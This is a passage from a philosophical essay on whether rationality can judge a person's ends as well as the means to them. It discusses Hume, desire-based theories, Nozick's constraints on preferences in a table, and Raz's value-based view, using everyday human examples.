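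Each of these standards, whether accuracy about oneself, coherence or lasting satisfaction, is itself a goal for the process of specification. If Ana needs a further goal to choose among them, and another to choose that one, she faces a regress. A similar regress arises in deciding how long to think, which itself takes thought. Russell and Subramanian avoided that one by comparing whole programs from outside, using a utility function that someone had supplied. Ana can't do the same, because she is still trying to settle her utility function.

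Ana can still stop deliberating. She can rely on some of her ends while she examines others, as Neurath's sailors stand on some planks while they replace others, and nothing forces her to question all of her ends at once. She also doesn't need a complete specification of them. If Leila suggests eating at six, Ana can have a long talk and still be in bed by eleven, so she can choose dinner without deciding which of these matters more. The regress is a problem mainly for someone who wants to show that Ana's final choice of ends was rational by a standard that doesn't depend on any ends she already has.

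### Hume's view

David Hume thought that no such standard existed. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. He took reason to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. A desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so it can't be false and, on his view, can't be contrary to reason.

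Hume allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink from a bottle without realising it contains petrol. But he held that, strictly speaking, only the belief is at fault. The same applies to choosing bad means. If a driver takes the wrong motorway to Memphis because he is mistaken about the roads, Hume would fault his belief about the roads but not his decision.

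This goes beyond the view usually called Humean, that reason can't criticise our ends but does require us to take suitable means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Broome to show why Hume's own position is hard to accept. I know that my hotel is on fire and that I can escape only through the window. I want to live, but I sit on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach me. I have no false beliefs, but I am clearly being irrational. A process-based definition counts me as irrational because singing on the windowsill is an ineffective method of surviving a fire.

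Many modern followers of Hume prefer a desire-based theory, on which a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things in themselves. This theory allows some criticism of goals. If a man wants health above everything but intends to smoke out of habit, he has no good reason for that intention. But the criticism always appeals to something else he wants, so if he wanted nothing as much as cigarettes, the theory would give no grounds for objecting.

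Amos Tversky, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, thought this was too permissive. In a 1975 passage that Stanovich and West quote, he suggested that there is probably as much irrationality in how we feel about outcomes as in how we choose actions. If so, a person could be irrational even if her method of choosing served her feelings perfectly.

### Nozick's constraints on preferences

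Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory, because everyone who discusses rationality accepts at least that much. He then asked whether it is the whole of rationality, and proposed 23 constraints that a rational person's preferences should meet. The table gives seven of them, six of which Pacuit lists in his slides. The examples are mostly mine:

| Constraint | Someone who violates it | What would put it right |
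|---|---|---|
| Preferences are transitive | The collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A | Changing any one of the three |
| Nobody desires something while desiring not to desire it | John, the reluctant smoker | Dropping either desire |
| A preference has a reason behind it, or the person would switch for a small gain | Someone who has no reason to prefer a blue mug but refuses $5 to prefer the green one | Finding a reason or becoming willing to switch |
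| Desires are in equilibrium with beliefs about their causes | A shopper who wants a perfume only because of an advertisement that she considers manipulative | Losing the desire or changing her mind about the advertisement |
| Nobody has a goal that she knows she has no feasible way of reaching | Someone who plans to attend the party in Plato's *Symposium* but knows that time travel is impossible | Giving up the goal |
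| Some goals are stable | Someone who adopts a new career plan every week | Keeping some of her plans, whichever they are |
| Nobody prefers being dead for no reason at all | Someone with exactly this preference | Giving it up or having a reason for it |

The constraints on transitivity, conflicting desires and stability require only coherence, either at one time or over a longer period. John can satisfy them by learning to hate cigarettes or by making peace with his habit. The constraint on causes also concerns coherence, but it helps identify the shopper's goal where observation couldn't. We have better grounds for treating the perfume as her goal if she still wants it after learning how the advertisement worked on her, and better grounds for calling the purchase a mistake if she no longer does.

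The constraint on reasons is a little more demanding, but many kinds of reason satisfy it. Nozick allowed the reason to be a reason for having the preference rather than for the thing preferred. Macintosh (1993) similarly says in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* that it can be rational to acquire a preference because having it will bring about something else one wants. For example, someone might learn to like lentils because people who like them find it easier to eat well. Her new preference is then a means to her health, and we can judge how she acquired it as we would judge any other method.

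The constraint on feasible routes rules out goals, but only in combination with the person's beliefs. It may also be too strict. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who is determined not to break down under torture although he is certain that he will. Nozick's constraint implies that he should give up this goal. But he may hold out longer if he keeps trying, and his friends may need that time to escape. We could redescribe his goal as holding out for as long as he can, which is feasible, but he may not think of it that way.

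Pacuit lists a related constraint against desiring what one knows is impossible, but this seems harder to defend. A widow who wishes her husband were alive doesn't seem irrational, as long as she doesn't act as though he were.

Of the seven constraints, the one on preferring death comes closest to ruling out a goal because of its content. Nozick's reason for it was that a person must be alive to make rational choices. One could object that this matters only to someone with other preferences, since anyone without them would lose nothing by being unable to choose. The constraint also permits preferring death for a reason, so it excludes much less than it first seems to.

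These seven constraints allow a person to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, as long as he has a reason, such as hatred of the human race, and his other preferences fit with this one. But they exclude many of the goals we might invent to make bad behaviour look successful, because such goals are rarely stable and the person seldom has any reason for them. A defender of process-based definitions can therefore use the constraints to narrow down the candidate goals without saying which goals are good.

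### Ends that are worth having

According to value-based theories, the ends we have reason to pursue depend on what is valuable, not on what we want. A madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything, and knows which button will start one, has no reason to press it, although the desire-based theory implies that he ought to.

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that having a goal is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a reason to act. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making that person's death his goal. Raz also imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food.

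A process-based definition that judges Annabel only by her own goals can't criticise her for an empty fridge, since her way of shopping serves her career well. Adding the value-based theory lets us say that she is neglecting something she has strong reason to do, but it isn't obvious that we should call this irrational. Raz holds that someone who fails to take the means to his ends is irrational in the same way whether his ends are good or evil. An incompetent poisoner and an incompetent doctor make the same kind of mistake, even though we want the poisoner to fail. This is a reason to criticise a person's ends separately from how she pursues them.

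The theory also requires us to know what is valuable, which people dispute at least as much as they dispute what is rational. Even if we knew, we often couldn't infer a particular person's goal. Raz points out that Annabel could spend her free time reading Conrad, reading Hardy or watching Orson Welles films. All are worth doing, and she does nothing wrong by choosing one and ignoring the others. Beating Leo at chess and keeping him interested in the game are both worthwhile too, so we would still have to find out which Dana was trying to do.
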